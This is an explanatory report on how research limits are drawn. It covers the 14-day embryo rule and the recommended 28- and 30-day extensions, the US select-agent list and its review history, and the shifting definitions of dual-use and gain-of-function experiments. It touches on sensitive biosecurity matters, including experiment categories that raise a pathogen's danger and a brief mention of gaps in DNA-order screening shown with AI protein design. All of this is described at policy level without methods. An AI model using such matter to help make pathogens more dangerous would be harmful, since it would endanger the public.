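Embryo models add to the pressure on the 14-day rule because scientists can only check whether a model of day 20 is accurate by comparing it with a real embryo at day 20. Models might also relieve some of that pressure by letting scientists study the third and fourth weeks without using embryos. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in a companion briefing on ethics, concluded that models are unlikely ever to replace embryo research because of the need for comparison.

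### From a ban to case review

In 2016, the year of the culture experiments, the ISSCR's guidelines still prohibited growing an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. *The beginning of becoming a human* points out that an experiment had to end once the streak appeared, however few days the embryo had spent in the dish. The ban also covered embryo-like structures that might be able to develop into a human being.

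Five years later the society removed the culture of human embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called on national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions of such research. If a country's public broadly supported the research and its laws allowed it, a specialised committee could consider individual proposals. The committee would have to be satisfied that the aims justified the extra time and that the scientists would use as few embryos as possible. The guidelines did not set a new time limit.

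Josephine Johnston, Françoise Baylis and Henry Greely, who work on bioethics and law, objected in a letter to *Nature* that the society had removed one limit without replacing it. Johnston's objection was consistent with her earlier support for reconsidering the rule, since she could want the limit moved and still want one to exist. In 2016 she had co-written a commentary that accompanied the Rockefeller paper and, according to Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*, called for a reappraisal of the 14-day limit.

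The change had no practical effect in Britain, where the law still set a 14-day limit. It mattered more in the United States, where guidelines had stopped the Rockefeller team. Under the 2021 version, a committee in the same position would have to decide whether its country "broadly supports" the research, though the society gave no way to measure this, and then choose a stopping point. The three critics were right that a legislature or a national inquiry would be better placed to make these decisions. The society could answer that it had no authority to choose a number for every country, and that the consensus behind its own ban was already breaking down.

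### Why 28 days, and then 30

National bodies preferred a new fixed limit. In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised the Dutch government to extend the limit to 28 days. The UK's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), also recommended 28 days in November 2024, with the authority approving each project beyond day 14. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced this at a conference on the fortieth anniversary of the Warnock report, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In 2025 an international group of experts set out a "roadmap" to 28 days. On 8 December 2026, after a review lasting nearly two years, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a maximum of 30 days.

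| Body | Year | Position on growing embryos past day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| ISSCR | 2016 | Prohibited |
| ISSCR | 2021 | Case review where the public and the law allow it; no maximum |
| Health Council of the Netherlands | 2023 | Allowed up to day 28 |
| HFEA | 2024 | Allowed up to day 28, with approval for each project |
| Nuffield Council | 2026 | Allowed up to day 30, with a separate limit for each project |

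The main scientific reason for a 28-day limit is that from around day 28, researchers can instead study tissue donated after miscarriages and terminations. Such tissue is very scarce before then, and researchers may not use living embryos after day 14, so embryologists call the third and fourth weeks a black box. During those weeks, the embryo forms the three layers of cells from which all its organs develop, the heart starts to beat, and the neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, closes. Errors in these processes can cause miscarriage, heart defects and spina bifida.

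This reason explains why the extension should stop at 28 days. After that point, scientists need living embryos less because they can learn from donated tissue instead. But access to this tissue is limited, according to a footnote in the Nuffield Council's ethics briefing. If it stays limited, researchers will be able to make the same case for day 35 that they now make for day 21. Governments that rely on this argument would do well to improve the supply of donated tissue when they change the law.

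A second reason for extending the limit to 28 days is that a four-week embryo still cannot feel anything. It has the beginnings of a nervous system but no working brain. Anyone who accepted the Warnock Committee's 14-day limit because embryos are not sentient by then should accept 28 days for the same reason. Some religious traditions could also allow a later limit. Many Islamic commentators place the arrival of the soul at 40 days at the earliest, and 40 days also matters in Jewish thought, although the Nuffield Council warns against reading either as a general endorsement of research before then.

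The Nuffield Council chose 30 days to give scientists more scope to study the closing of the neural tube and the formation of early organs. The tube normally finishes closing at about day 28, so a limit set exactly there would cut off some embryos just before the event researchers most want to see, and slow ones well before it. This is a sensible reason to allow two more days, but a similar reason could always be found for another two, because embryos vary and another event always soon follows.

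Under the council's scheme, applicants would have to justify a time limit for their own project, and the HFEA would make it an enforceable condition of the licence. Research past day 14 would face closer review instead of a ban, and the ban would move to day 30. This revises the rule in two ways, by moving the limit and by adding case-by-case review. It also answers the critics of the ISSCR's 2021 guidelines, because committees would have discretion only below a fixed ceiling. The HFEA already licenses and inspects every embryo project in Britain, so it would not have to build the system from scratch. A country without such a regulator could copy the 30-day limit much more easily than the supervision.

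### What would replace the primitive streak

Parliament could not extend the limit just by changing the number of days, because the 1990 Act also stops research once the primitive streak appears. In its 2017 discussion of the limit, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics observed that "primitive streak rule" would strictly be the better name. If Parliament only changed 14 to 30, researchers would still have to stop at about day 15. Parliament would also have to remove the reference to the streak or replace it with a marker that fits the later date.

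The closing of the neural tube is an obvious candidate for a stopping point, since it happens at about the right time and an embryologist can see it. But scientists want the extension partly to study this closure, and a law that ended the experiment as soon as the tube closed would stop them from studying what followed. The first heartbeat would be easier for the public to understand, but it comes at around day 22 and would rule out the last week. Signs of brain activity are closer to the moral concern about sentience, but they appear too late to restrain anyone working within 30 days.

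None of these has the streak's connection with individuality. An extension would give up the argument from twins and have to rely instead on sentience, the likely benefits or public agreement. Parliament could limit embryo research by counting days without reference to a marker, which Warnock thought most workable. It could not do this for embryo models, because they have no date of fertilisation. Any legal limit on their development would have to refer to a stage or a capacity, and experts would sometimes disagree about whether a particular model had reached it.

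### The case for staying at 14

Some people who do not believe that embryos have full moral status still oppose extension because they think it is too early. Scientists have been able to study days 7 to 14 only since 2016 and still have plenty to learn about them. It is also uncertain how faithfully an embryo in a dish would reproduce the third and fourth weeks of pregnancy, when an embryo in the womb depends increasingly on its placenta. In 2017 the Nuffield Council found no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer culture, but by 2026 it saw a strong case for extension. The monkey experiments took place in between, but nobody had shown that the method works in humans, and nobody could lawfully do so in Britain. The rule prevents scientists from producing the best evidence for changing it, which is a reason not to demand proof of benefit in advance, but also a reason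 to discount confident promises.

Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, made the second point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, a collection of comments on the Nuffield findings. Scientists once told the public that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, she argued, and those claims now look exaggerated. Scientists are now making the promises about research after day 14, and they stand to gain most directly from the change. Norah Fogarty, a developmental biologist at King's College London, replied in effect that if the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, scientists have to study the stages at which these arise. That requires studying living embryos after day 14 only if scientists could learn something from them that they cannot learn from donated tissue, animals and models,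 which probably varies by condition.

A shortage of donated embryos would also limit what an extension could achieve in practice. The number donated to research in the UK fell from around 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. The Nuffield Council says a single intensive laboratory might use about 300 a year, so the 2019 figure would supply roughly two. Only 12 fertility clinics actively recruit donors, and British law requires donors to consent to a specific project, neither of which an extension would change.

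### What the public has said

A 2017 YouGov poll for the BBC asked 1,740 people in the UK about extending the limit to 28 days. Forty-eight per cent were in favour, 19 per cent wanted to keep the existing limit, 10 per cent wanted to ban embryo research and 23 per cent did not know. Supporters of the extension therefore outnumbered opponents by about five to three, though most respondents had probably not thought about the subject for long beforehand.

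Public dialogues are meant to correct for this by giving a smaller group time and information. In a 2023 dialogue for the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British research programme, participants were generally open to reviewing the limit or extending it modestly, especially for research on miscarriage, developmental disorders and IVF. They also worried about slippery slopes and misuse, and wanted clear boundaries. For its own review, the Nuffield Council held a Citizens' Summit of about 110 people in 2026, along with conversations in communities that medical research often neglects. The Council's recommendations reflect the priorities participants expressed, including a clear legal limit, an expectation of public benefit and strong oversight.

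Smajdor's complaint has some force here, because participants in a dialogue learn about the likely benefits largely from scientists. The poll is less open to that complaint and had a similar result, so it would be hard to argue that the organisers manufactured the support. The dialogues provide more information about the conditions people attach to their support. People who accept a longer limit still seem to want a limit, which counts against the ISSCR's open-ended version and in favour of a fixed maximum.

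### The slippery slope

Critics of embryo research have long warned that each permission makes the next harder to refuse. On this argument, extending the 14-day rule would eventually lead to research on much older embryos, then fetuses, and perhaps newborns. People who make the argument may not object to research at day 15 itself, but they doubt that anyone could enforce a later limit.

British experience since 1990 gives them some support. Parliament had allowed embryo research mainly on infertility, miscarriage and congenital disease, but in 2001 it added serious disease in general and the study of embryo development. In 2008 it allowed research on embryos that mix human and animal material. Calls to extend the 14-day limit began as soon as scientists came close to reaching it. The ISSCR moved from banning research past 14 days to setting no maximum in five years, and the limit proposed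 in Britain rose from 28 to 30 days in two years.

On the other side, the statutory limit has stayed at 14 days for 36 years, through both of those revisions. No body in the table has proposed going beyond the first month or so, let alone allowing research on fetuses. The timing also suggests that the original permission did not cause the pressure for a longer limit. If it had, the pressure should have built up gradually after 1990, but there was hardly any until 2016, when a new culture method arrived. People sought a longer limit because it had become possible to keep embryos alive longer, and work on mice would have made that possible whether or not Parliament had allowed research on human embryos up to day 14.

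This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it implies that a 30-day limit would go unchallenged only until scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Sarah Chan, a bioethicist whose view the Nuffield Council's ethics briefing describes, sees the rule as a fence at which society pauses to decide whether to go on, so reconsidering it is not a sign of sliding down a slippery slope. The British process fits that description well, with a regulator's recommendation, a long review and a decision left to Parliament. But a society can also slide slowly and with full consultation. Whether the next limit holds will depend on whether the reasons for setting it there still apply when scientists reach it. The most promising of those reasons is the claim that donated tissue can be used instead of embryos after four weeks.

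Extending the limit could also damage trust, even if no further extensions followed, because people who feared a series of them would take the first as confirmation. Many other countries based their limits on Britain's, and some might adopt a longer one, relying on a public debate that only Britain had held.

### British law in December 2026

None of these recommendations has changed the law, so the 14-day limit and its criminal penalty still stand. The HFEA says any new limit is a matter for Parliament. A scientist who grows a stem-cell model to a stage resembling day 21 needs no embryo research licence and is subject only to the voluntary code and any conditions set by a university or funder. The Nuffield Council has asked for legislation covering both the embryo limit and stem-cell models in the same Act.

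## How does a list of dangerous pathogens get written, kept current and outrun?

Congress requires officials to review the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, at least every two years, whereas Britain's Parliament has left the 14-day limit unchanged since 1990. One recent review of the list took nearly five years. Despite these reviews, the list still relies mainly on the names of organisms, although scientists can now build organisms from their genetic sequences and combine parts of different ones.

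### From mail-order plague to the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio who had belonged to the white-supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier in Maryland. A telephone operator at the supplier raised the alarm, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, and police seized the freeze-dried bacteria before anyone could revive them. At the time, people could send and receive such organisms without a federal licence and without reporting it, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* (2013). Owning plague bacteria was not a crime either, and prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over how he had placed the order. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 18 months' probation, The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports.

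A 1990 law already banned people from holding biological agents as weapons. Prosecutors had to prove that the holder's intentions were not peaceful, according to the National Research Council report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). Harris said he was researching a book. The 1990 law was a standard, because a court had to judge what somebody meant to do. With a list of named organisms, the court only has to find out what is in the vial and whether its owner has registered.

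In 1996 Congress told the health department to draw up such a list and regulate transfers of the agents on it. The rules took effect in April 1997. They dealt with the weakness that Harris had exposed, but did not cover a laboratory that already had anthrax in its freezer and never shipped any.

In October 2001 somebody posted four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, according to *Bioterrorism*, a short official history by the Federal Select Agent Program. Investigators tried to trace the strain through the country's laboratories, but few had kept good enough records. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups from having select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions and, unless they were permanent US residents, citizens of countries the government considered sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the rules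 to cover possession and use as well as transfers. It also gave the agriculture department its own list, for threats to animals and plants. The agriculture and health departments jointly regulate "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and livestock.

### What a listing requires

Listing an agent triggers legal requirements for any laboratory that holds it. A laboratory may work with any agent on the list after registering, but holding one without registering is a crime. A registered laboratory has to write a security plan based on its own risks, inspect itself every year, keep records for three years and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI runs a background check on everyone with access. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine and up to ten years in prison.

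Laboratories must also keep a running inventory, which the National Research Council describes as perhaps the most controversial requirement. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a thief could take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. An earlier committee of the council had called vial counts unreliable and warned that they gave a false sense of security. Tracking quantities is more useful for toxins, which do not multiply, and the rules exempt small amounts of them.

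At first the list treated every agent alike. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the two departments to pick out a top group, Tier 1, of agents that posed "the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" with the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating damage to the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. He also asked them to consider shortening the list. His order, reprinted with the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, cited concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance were discouraging legitimate research.

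The departments created Tier 1 in their biennial review of October 2012. Laboratories holding Tier 1 agents need tighter physical and information security, and their staff must enrol in an occupational health programme. In the same review, the health department added three viruses, including the one that causes SARS, and removed several agents, among them the fungi that cause Valley fever, a lung infection (*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, Federal Register, 2012).

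A second tier reduces the burden of over-inclusion, because labs no longer have to keep moderately dangerous agents under the strictest security. It also creates a second boundary for people to argue about.

### How officials choose the entries

The 2002 Act requires the health secretary to consider four things before listing an agent: how it affects human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether drugs and vaccines work against it, and anything else the secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the health department's side of the programme, breaks these into more specific questions, such as what proportion of patients die, how long the agent survives in the air and how easily someone could produce it. The agriculture secretary uses similar criteria, which since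 2018 have included whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list.

None of these criteria has a numerical cut-off. A laboratory manager can check in a minute whether an organism is on the list, but the officials who decide what goes on it apply a standard. They do the difficult work, as Kaplow's account of rules would predict.

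They also weigh non-biological considerations, which the council's committee said include public perception, economic impact and intelligence reports. The committee wrote that "select agent" is "not a scientific description; it is a policy designation". In 2004 the government left the SARS virus off the list partly because the restrictions could have slowed work on diagnostics and vaccines. It added the virus in 2012, although the virus was no more dangerous than it had been in 2004.

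In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022) tried to make the choice more systematic. They scored 73 pathogens, some listed and some not, from 0 to 10 on each of 15 criteria, and asked 13 experts which criteria mattered most. For each pathogen, they multiplied each score by the criterion's weight, added the results and divided by the total for a pathogen scoring 10 on every criterion.

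The choice of weights can decide which pathogens are listed. Suppose, with invented figures, that pathogen A scores 10 for deadliness and 2 for contagiousness, pathogen B scores 3 and 8, and anything above 0.5 is listed.

| Weight on deadliness : contagiousness | A | B | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | A only |
| 1 : 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Both |
| 1 : 3 | 0.40 | 0.68 | B only |

Pillai and colleagues calculated two totals for each pathogen, one for how easily someone could mount an attack with it and one for how bad the consequences would be, and varied the weights of the criteria thousands of times. Anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola exceeded both cut-offs every time. SARS did so in 60 per cent of trials with the criteria grouped one way and 7 per cent with them grouped another way. For a highly pathogenic bird flu, the figures were 0 and 67 per cent. The bacterium that produces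 botulinum toxin never exceeded both, although it is in Tier 1.

The scores formed a continuum, but the scientists still thought numerical thresholds were plausible because their results largely agreed with the existing list. In their simpler plots, that agreement was partly a result of their method, since they had drawn the cut-offs around agents already listed. The trials with varied weights were a fairer test because they chose those cut-offs to exclude four imaginary pathogens with obvious shortcomings as weapons. Some pathogens clearly belong on any such list, but whether lower-scoring ones do depends on how much officials care about one kind of harm compared with another.

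### One review, from 2020 to 2025

The law requires a review at least every two years, but a review can take much longer than that to change anything. The review that began in 2020 went as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | Both departments ask for comments on possible removals |
| June to December 2020 | A committee of government experts meets seven times to consider the comments on the health department's list |
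| 30 January 2024 | Both departments publish proposed rules |
| 1 April 2024 | The comment period ends |
| 17 December 2024 | Both departments publish final rules |
| 16 January 2025 | The changes take effect |

That is four years and ten months, more than three of which passed between the committee's last meeting and the proposal. Public opposition does not explain the delay, since 325 of the 335 comments the health department received in 2020 favoured removing at least one species of *Brucella*, the bacteria at the centre of the review. Only two favoured keeping them, according to the final rule, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024).

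Officials can act faster to add an agent or suspend the rules for one. In November 2021, during this review, the health department listed a new kind of laboratory-made coronavirus. In 2024 the head of the agriculture department's inspection service exempted H5 bird flu viruses from its select-agent rules for three years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), a collection of notices to laboratories, says the exemption was meant to let more laboratories study the viruses.

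Removing an agent permanently is harder. The council's committee put this down to a lack of precise removal criteria. Officials probably also fear blame. If somebody misuses an agent they have just removed, people will know whose decision it was, but few will notice if keeping an agent on the list prevents a vaccine trial.

### What changed and why

The departments removed five agents. Three were species of *Brucella*, which cause brucellosis, a disease people can catch from cattle, goats and other animals. The other two were African horse sickness virus and the plant pathogen *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*.

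For *Brucella*, the health department cited low mortality, rare spread between people and the availability of effective drugs. *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a rule from the agriculture department's inspection service, APHIS, adds that an attacker would need a high concentration of *Brucella abortus* to cause disease, and that modern cattle farming limits its spread. The plant pathogen can survive only in its host and is hard to produce in bulk.

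One commenter wanted African horse sickness to stay on the list because it kills many of the horses it infects, no vaccine is available in the United States, and the insects that carry it live there. APHIS agreed that the disease is deadly but replied that the law is about whether someone is likely to use an agent for terrorism and how bad the results would be. The virus cannot spread without the insects, which makes it a poor weapon, and in an outbreak the department could draw on vaccines from abroad. The commenter had pointed out that finding the right vaccine might take months, which APHIS did not really address. Its reply makes sense only if the list is for weapons and other laws deal with natural outbreaks.

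The health department moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1. The virus spreads between people and kills an estimated 40 to 100 per cent of those it infects. Nine of the ten people who commented opposed the change, and most said the department had not shown why Nipah was worse than other listed viruses in the highest risk group. The complaint was reasonable, since the department described Nipah's dangers at length without comparing them with those of the other viruses. But the change cost little, because every laboratory registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents and had the security in place.

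The department had also proposed removing the bacteria that make botulinum toxin from Tier 1 while leaving the toxin in. It accepted that the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard. Commenters pointed out that the bacteria make the toxin, so a laboratory might have to switch between two sets of rules during one experiment. The department kept the bacteria in Tier 1 to avoid confusion. In Schauer's terms, it knowingly chose an over-inclusive rule because the more accurate one would have been harder to follow and enforce.

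The department made a similar choice about monkeypox. One of the two main variants, clade II, has been exempt since 2012. The department considered listing only the other variant, but common tests do not distinguish between the two. It kept "monkeypox virus" on the list, so a sample counts as a select agent until somebody shows that it is clade II.

For conotoxins, poisons originally found in cone snails, the department doubled the exempt amount from 100 to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled attacks in which people inhaled or swallowed various toxins, and the lethal doses of conotoxins were comparable to those of other toxins with much higher exempt amounts. This number has a better basis than most in research governance because officials derived it from the quantity needed to cause harm, though it still depends on which attacks they chose to model.

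### What listing costs research

One argument for removing *Brucella* was that listing it had hindered research on protecting livestock from brucellosis. According to APHIS, the rules had in effect prohibited vaccine trials in which animals catch the disease naturally from one another, and had discouraged studies of large animals. Few couriers would carry the samples, so shipping became too expensive for many laboratories, and they shared fewer strains. Ranchers and state vets wanted better tests and vaccines, including for wild animals that carry the disease.

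The department cited Valley fever as a precedent. It said that since the fungi that cause it came off the list in 2012, scientists have done more research and doctors have become more familiar with the disease. The department gave no figures, and interest might have grown anyway as the disease became more of a concern in California.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published the best-known attempt to measure how much the rules hindered research. They compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, counting papers, authors, newcomers to the field and collaborations between institutions. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not on the list. By most of these measures the regulated fields grew after 2002, with more scientists publishing more papers and more institutions working together. But authors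 left these fields faster than they left *Klebsiella* research, and each dollar bought far less research. *Pathogen Security*, a later review, gives the number of papers per million dollars of funding.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Number of times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The fall for *Klebsiella* shows that papers were becoming more expensive even without the rules. If the other two would have fallen by the same proportion anyway, they fell by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

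The laws don't explain all of that either. After the letters, the government put a lot of new money into biodefence. New laboratories take years to produce papers, and a sudden increase in funding usually makes each dollar less productive for a while. The same laws covered both organisms, so something else must explain why anthrax research fared so much worse. It may have attracted more of the new money. The rules may also have changed less for Ebola, which scientists were already studying in the highest-containment laboratories.

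Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules caused at least part of the drop. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers had said paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said it took her about a month to get clearance for a top-containment laboratory in 1998, and that by 2010 newcomers were waiting six to nine months for access even to the level below. Some of her difficulties came from Army rules that were stricter than the federal ones.

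Casman also told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration with scientists abroad. But the study found that American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola after 2002, and fewer only in the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

The rules may also have changed what scientists study. Anthrax does harm with a toxin and protects itself from the immune system with a capsule. Scientists can study the toxin using a weakened strain that is exempt from the rules, but most work on the capsule requires a regulated strain. The National Research Council cites two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, who found about ten times as many papers on the toxin as on the capsule and thought the regulations were the most likely reason. Working with a weakened strain is safer, so it isn't gaming the rules. But parts of the capsule have proved effective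 in vaccines, so this shift may have made the country less prepared for an anthrax attack.

The rules may still be worth the burden they impose, since papers per dollar is only a proxy and nobody can count the attacks the rules prevented. But the burden is large enough that listing a pathogen needlessly does real damage, and *Brucella* stayed on the list for nearly five years after the government began considering its removal.

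### When a name is not enough

The list works best when people transfer organisms as physical samples. A registered sender labels a sample with the organism's name, and a registered recipient signs for it. But DNA synthesis allows someone to make a virus from its genetic sequence without having a sample. In the ten years before the council's report, the price of synthetic DNA halved every 18 to 24 months.

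The law covers a listed virus no matter how someone makes it, as long as the genetic material can produce an infectious form. It is harder to decide how much a sequence can differ from the original before it stops being the listed virus. Organisms vary in nature, and scientists routinely alter them. A single change can make a virus harmless, while many changes elsewhere may have no effect.

In 2004 Congress passed a law that applied to any virus with at least 85 per cent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. This could mean 85 per cent of the sequence's length or 85 per cent similarity to it. Some related viruses are about 96 per cent similar in their proteins, so on the second reading the law might have criminalised work with vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers called for the law's repeal. In 2008 the Justice Department said that the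 law applied only to viruses that cause smallpox. That interpretation was sensible, but it removed the bright line, because nobody can tell from a sequence alone whether a new relative of smallpox would cause the disease.

The government's advisers had also asked whether officials could replace the list of names with a system that predicted from a sequence how dangerous an organism would be. The council's committee took on this task and concluded in its 2010 report, subtitled *A Brighter Line*, that such prediction was not feasible. Whether a pathogen causes disease depends on its interaction with its host and surroundings, and the only reliable guide to its danger was experience with it. The committee therefore thought a backward-looking list was appropriate.

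It did think that scientists could classify a new sequence by deciding which known group it belongs to. For each listed agent, officials would specify which genes had to be present and how closely each had to resemble the original. A company that makes DNA to order could then check a sequence by computer and get a definite answer. A separate, voluntary system would put a "yellow flag" on worrying sequences that the law did not cover.

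This would make the line clearer but not more accurate. The test could classify a sequence as a listed virus even if it produced nothing that could infect anyone, and it could miss a dangerous new organism. The committee called the system feasible but did not recommend it, because it had not examined the costs. It did recommend that officials define the boundary around each name clearly enough for a company to apply it.

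The committee also advised against a special research programme to improve prediction for the sake of the rules, because anyone who can predict from a sequence how dangerous a pathogen will be can also use that ability to design a worse one. The committee expected this kind of prediction to take decades and perhaps more than a century. That forecast dates from a time when scientists had designed only a handful of new proteins from scratch. Researchers have since found gaps in how companies screen DNA orders, including some that they demonstrated in 2025 with AI protein design. The select-agent rules are of limited help with these gaps. They cover whole viral genomes but not shorter sequences that might cause concern, as the 2026 legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains.

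### Listing what somebody did

Scientists can also combine parts of different organisms into a chimera. In 2010 the council's committee thought chimeras were beyond the scope of the select-agent rules. It considered the more ambitious ones extraordinarily difficult to make and expected simpler modifications of listed agents to be a more pressing problem.

Eleven years later the health department listed one type. The list included SARS but not SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, because regulating SARS-CoV-2 during the pandemic would have obstructed doctors and vaccine developers. A scientist could therefore start with an unlisted virus and give it features of a listed one. Since 17 November 2021 the list has included any virus made by deliberately adding to SARS-CoV-2 genetic material for the features that make SARS harmful.

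This entry describes how a virus was altered, so it covers viruses that nobody has made yet, which a list of existing organisms cannot do. But applying it takes more judgement, because somebody has to decide which SARS genes count. It is also narrow, since it would not cover the same kind of experiment with two other coronaviruses, or a virus that acquired the same genes naturally.

The rules on weakened strains take a similar approach. A vaccine strain of Junín virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, had been exempt since 2003, but an exemption lapses if somebody restores or increases a strain's ability to cause disease. In December 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program announced that certain changes to the vaccine strain had this effect, so the altered versions were select agents. Officials could regulate them without writing a new entry, but they needed evidence that the changes had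 made the virus more dangerous.

Officials can also make an entry broader. In the 2024 review they replaced "Ebola virus" with "Ebolavirus", the name of the whole genus, to follow a change in scientific naming. Any new species virologists add to the genus now becomes a select agent without a separate government decision. This keeps the entry current, but virologists classify viruses by how they are related, so the list may gain a species that is harmless to people. Officials still have to add dangerous viruses from other families themselves.

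During the 2024 review, one commenter argued that a list could no longer deal with engineered and unknown threats, and that the government should regulate according to risk instead. Another wanted oversight of the genetic material from which someone could make select agents. The health department agreed that dangerous agents were becoming easier to synthesise and promised to study the issue. On replacing the list, it answered in the Federal Register that the law requires it to maintain one. The White House's policy on dual-use research once relied on 15 named agents, and the White House could move away from lists in that policy in 2026, but doing the same for select agents would require an Act of Congress.

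## How have dangerous experiments been defined, and why did the definition keep changing?

The select-agent rules control who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but they put few limits on what a registered laboratory does with it. Since 2004, American scientists and officials have tried to define the experiments that deserve separate scrutiny. Their definitions have combined three questions: which organism the scientists are using, what they are doing to it, and how bad the result could be. Anyone can answer the first by checking a list, but the third takes judgement. The definition that the US government adopted in 2026 depends mostly on the third.

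### Seven experiments of concern

In 2004 the National Academies, private bodies that advise the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee behind it. The committee found that rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from microbes, but that no body anywhere was responsible for deciding, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. It recommended such a review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", which are listed below next to the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy.

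| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine |
| Confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs | Confer resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, or help the agent evade detection |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhance the agent's harmful consequences |
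| Make a pathogen more transmissible | Increase the agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Alter the range of hosts it infects | Alter the range of hosts or tissues it infects |
| Help it evade diagnosis or detection | Included with resistance to treatment |
| Turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | Partly included with stability and dissemination |
| No equivalent class | Make a human, animal or plant population more susceptible |
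| No separate class | Generate or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent |

The Fink committee defined its seven classes of experiments by their effects, so the classes apply to any microbe. It chose experiments that were already feasible or soon would be, left out improbable scenarios, and expected that the classes would eventually have to cover a much wider range of threats. It did not think laboratories could apply seven short phrases unaided, so it asked for a federal advisory committee to turn them into detailed guidelines. It also opposed a new class of "sensitive but unclassified" research because it thought "inevitably general and vague categories" would scare scientists away from biodefence. That worried the committee more than the risk of accidentally publishing something dangerous.

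The government followed the committee's advice to create a science advisory board. In 2007 the board proposed a general definition of "dual-use research of concern": research that, on current understanding, scientists could reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten health, agriculture or the environment. Someone might eventually misuse almost any discovery in biology, so the board included the words "reasonably" and "directly" to keep the category small. It also reworked the seven classes into something close to the 2026 column, but neither version was binding.

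### The bird-flu dispute

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but in the early 2000s it killed an estimated 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a laboratory version that could pass between mammals (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The work came from two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

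The Fink report's definition, written seven years earlier, clearly covered these experiments in its classes on transmissibility and host range, but nobody had to apply it before the work began. The advisory board first recommended that journals publish the two papers with some of the methods removed. It later supported publication of revised versions, and the health secretary agreed on 20 April 2012, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Bird-flu researchers voluntarily halted their experiments until January 2013.

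The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out the arguments that followed. "Gain of function" means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but since 2011 most people have used it for experiments like these. Supporters say these experiments show which mutations to watch for and help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile. Critics answer that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic, and that safer methods would teach scientists nearly as much. Supporters reply that only altering the virus can prove that a natural one could become transmissible. If they are right, no definition can ban the dangerous part of the experiment and still allow the informative part, because they are the same part.

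### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The White House issued its first policy on such research on 29 March 2012, during the bird-flu dispute. HHS, the federal health department, said the policy covered "a well-defined subset" of the life sciences. It listed 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, defined by their effects. The University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background* explains that an experiment had to involve a listed agent or toxin and fall into one of the seven categories, so altering the host range of an unlisted virus did not count.

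That gave 105 possible combinations of agent and effect. A project that matched one of them still had to meet a general definition, which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* quotes. The definition closely followed the board's 2007 wording but added that the threat had to be "significant". The policy therefore applied a bright line first and then a standard. Most scientists could see from the list of 15 agents that the policy did not apply to them, and only the remaining few had to consider effects and threats.

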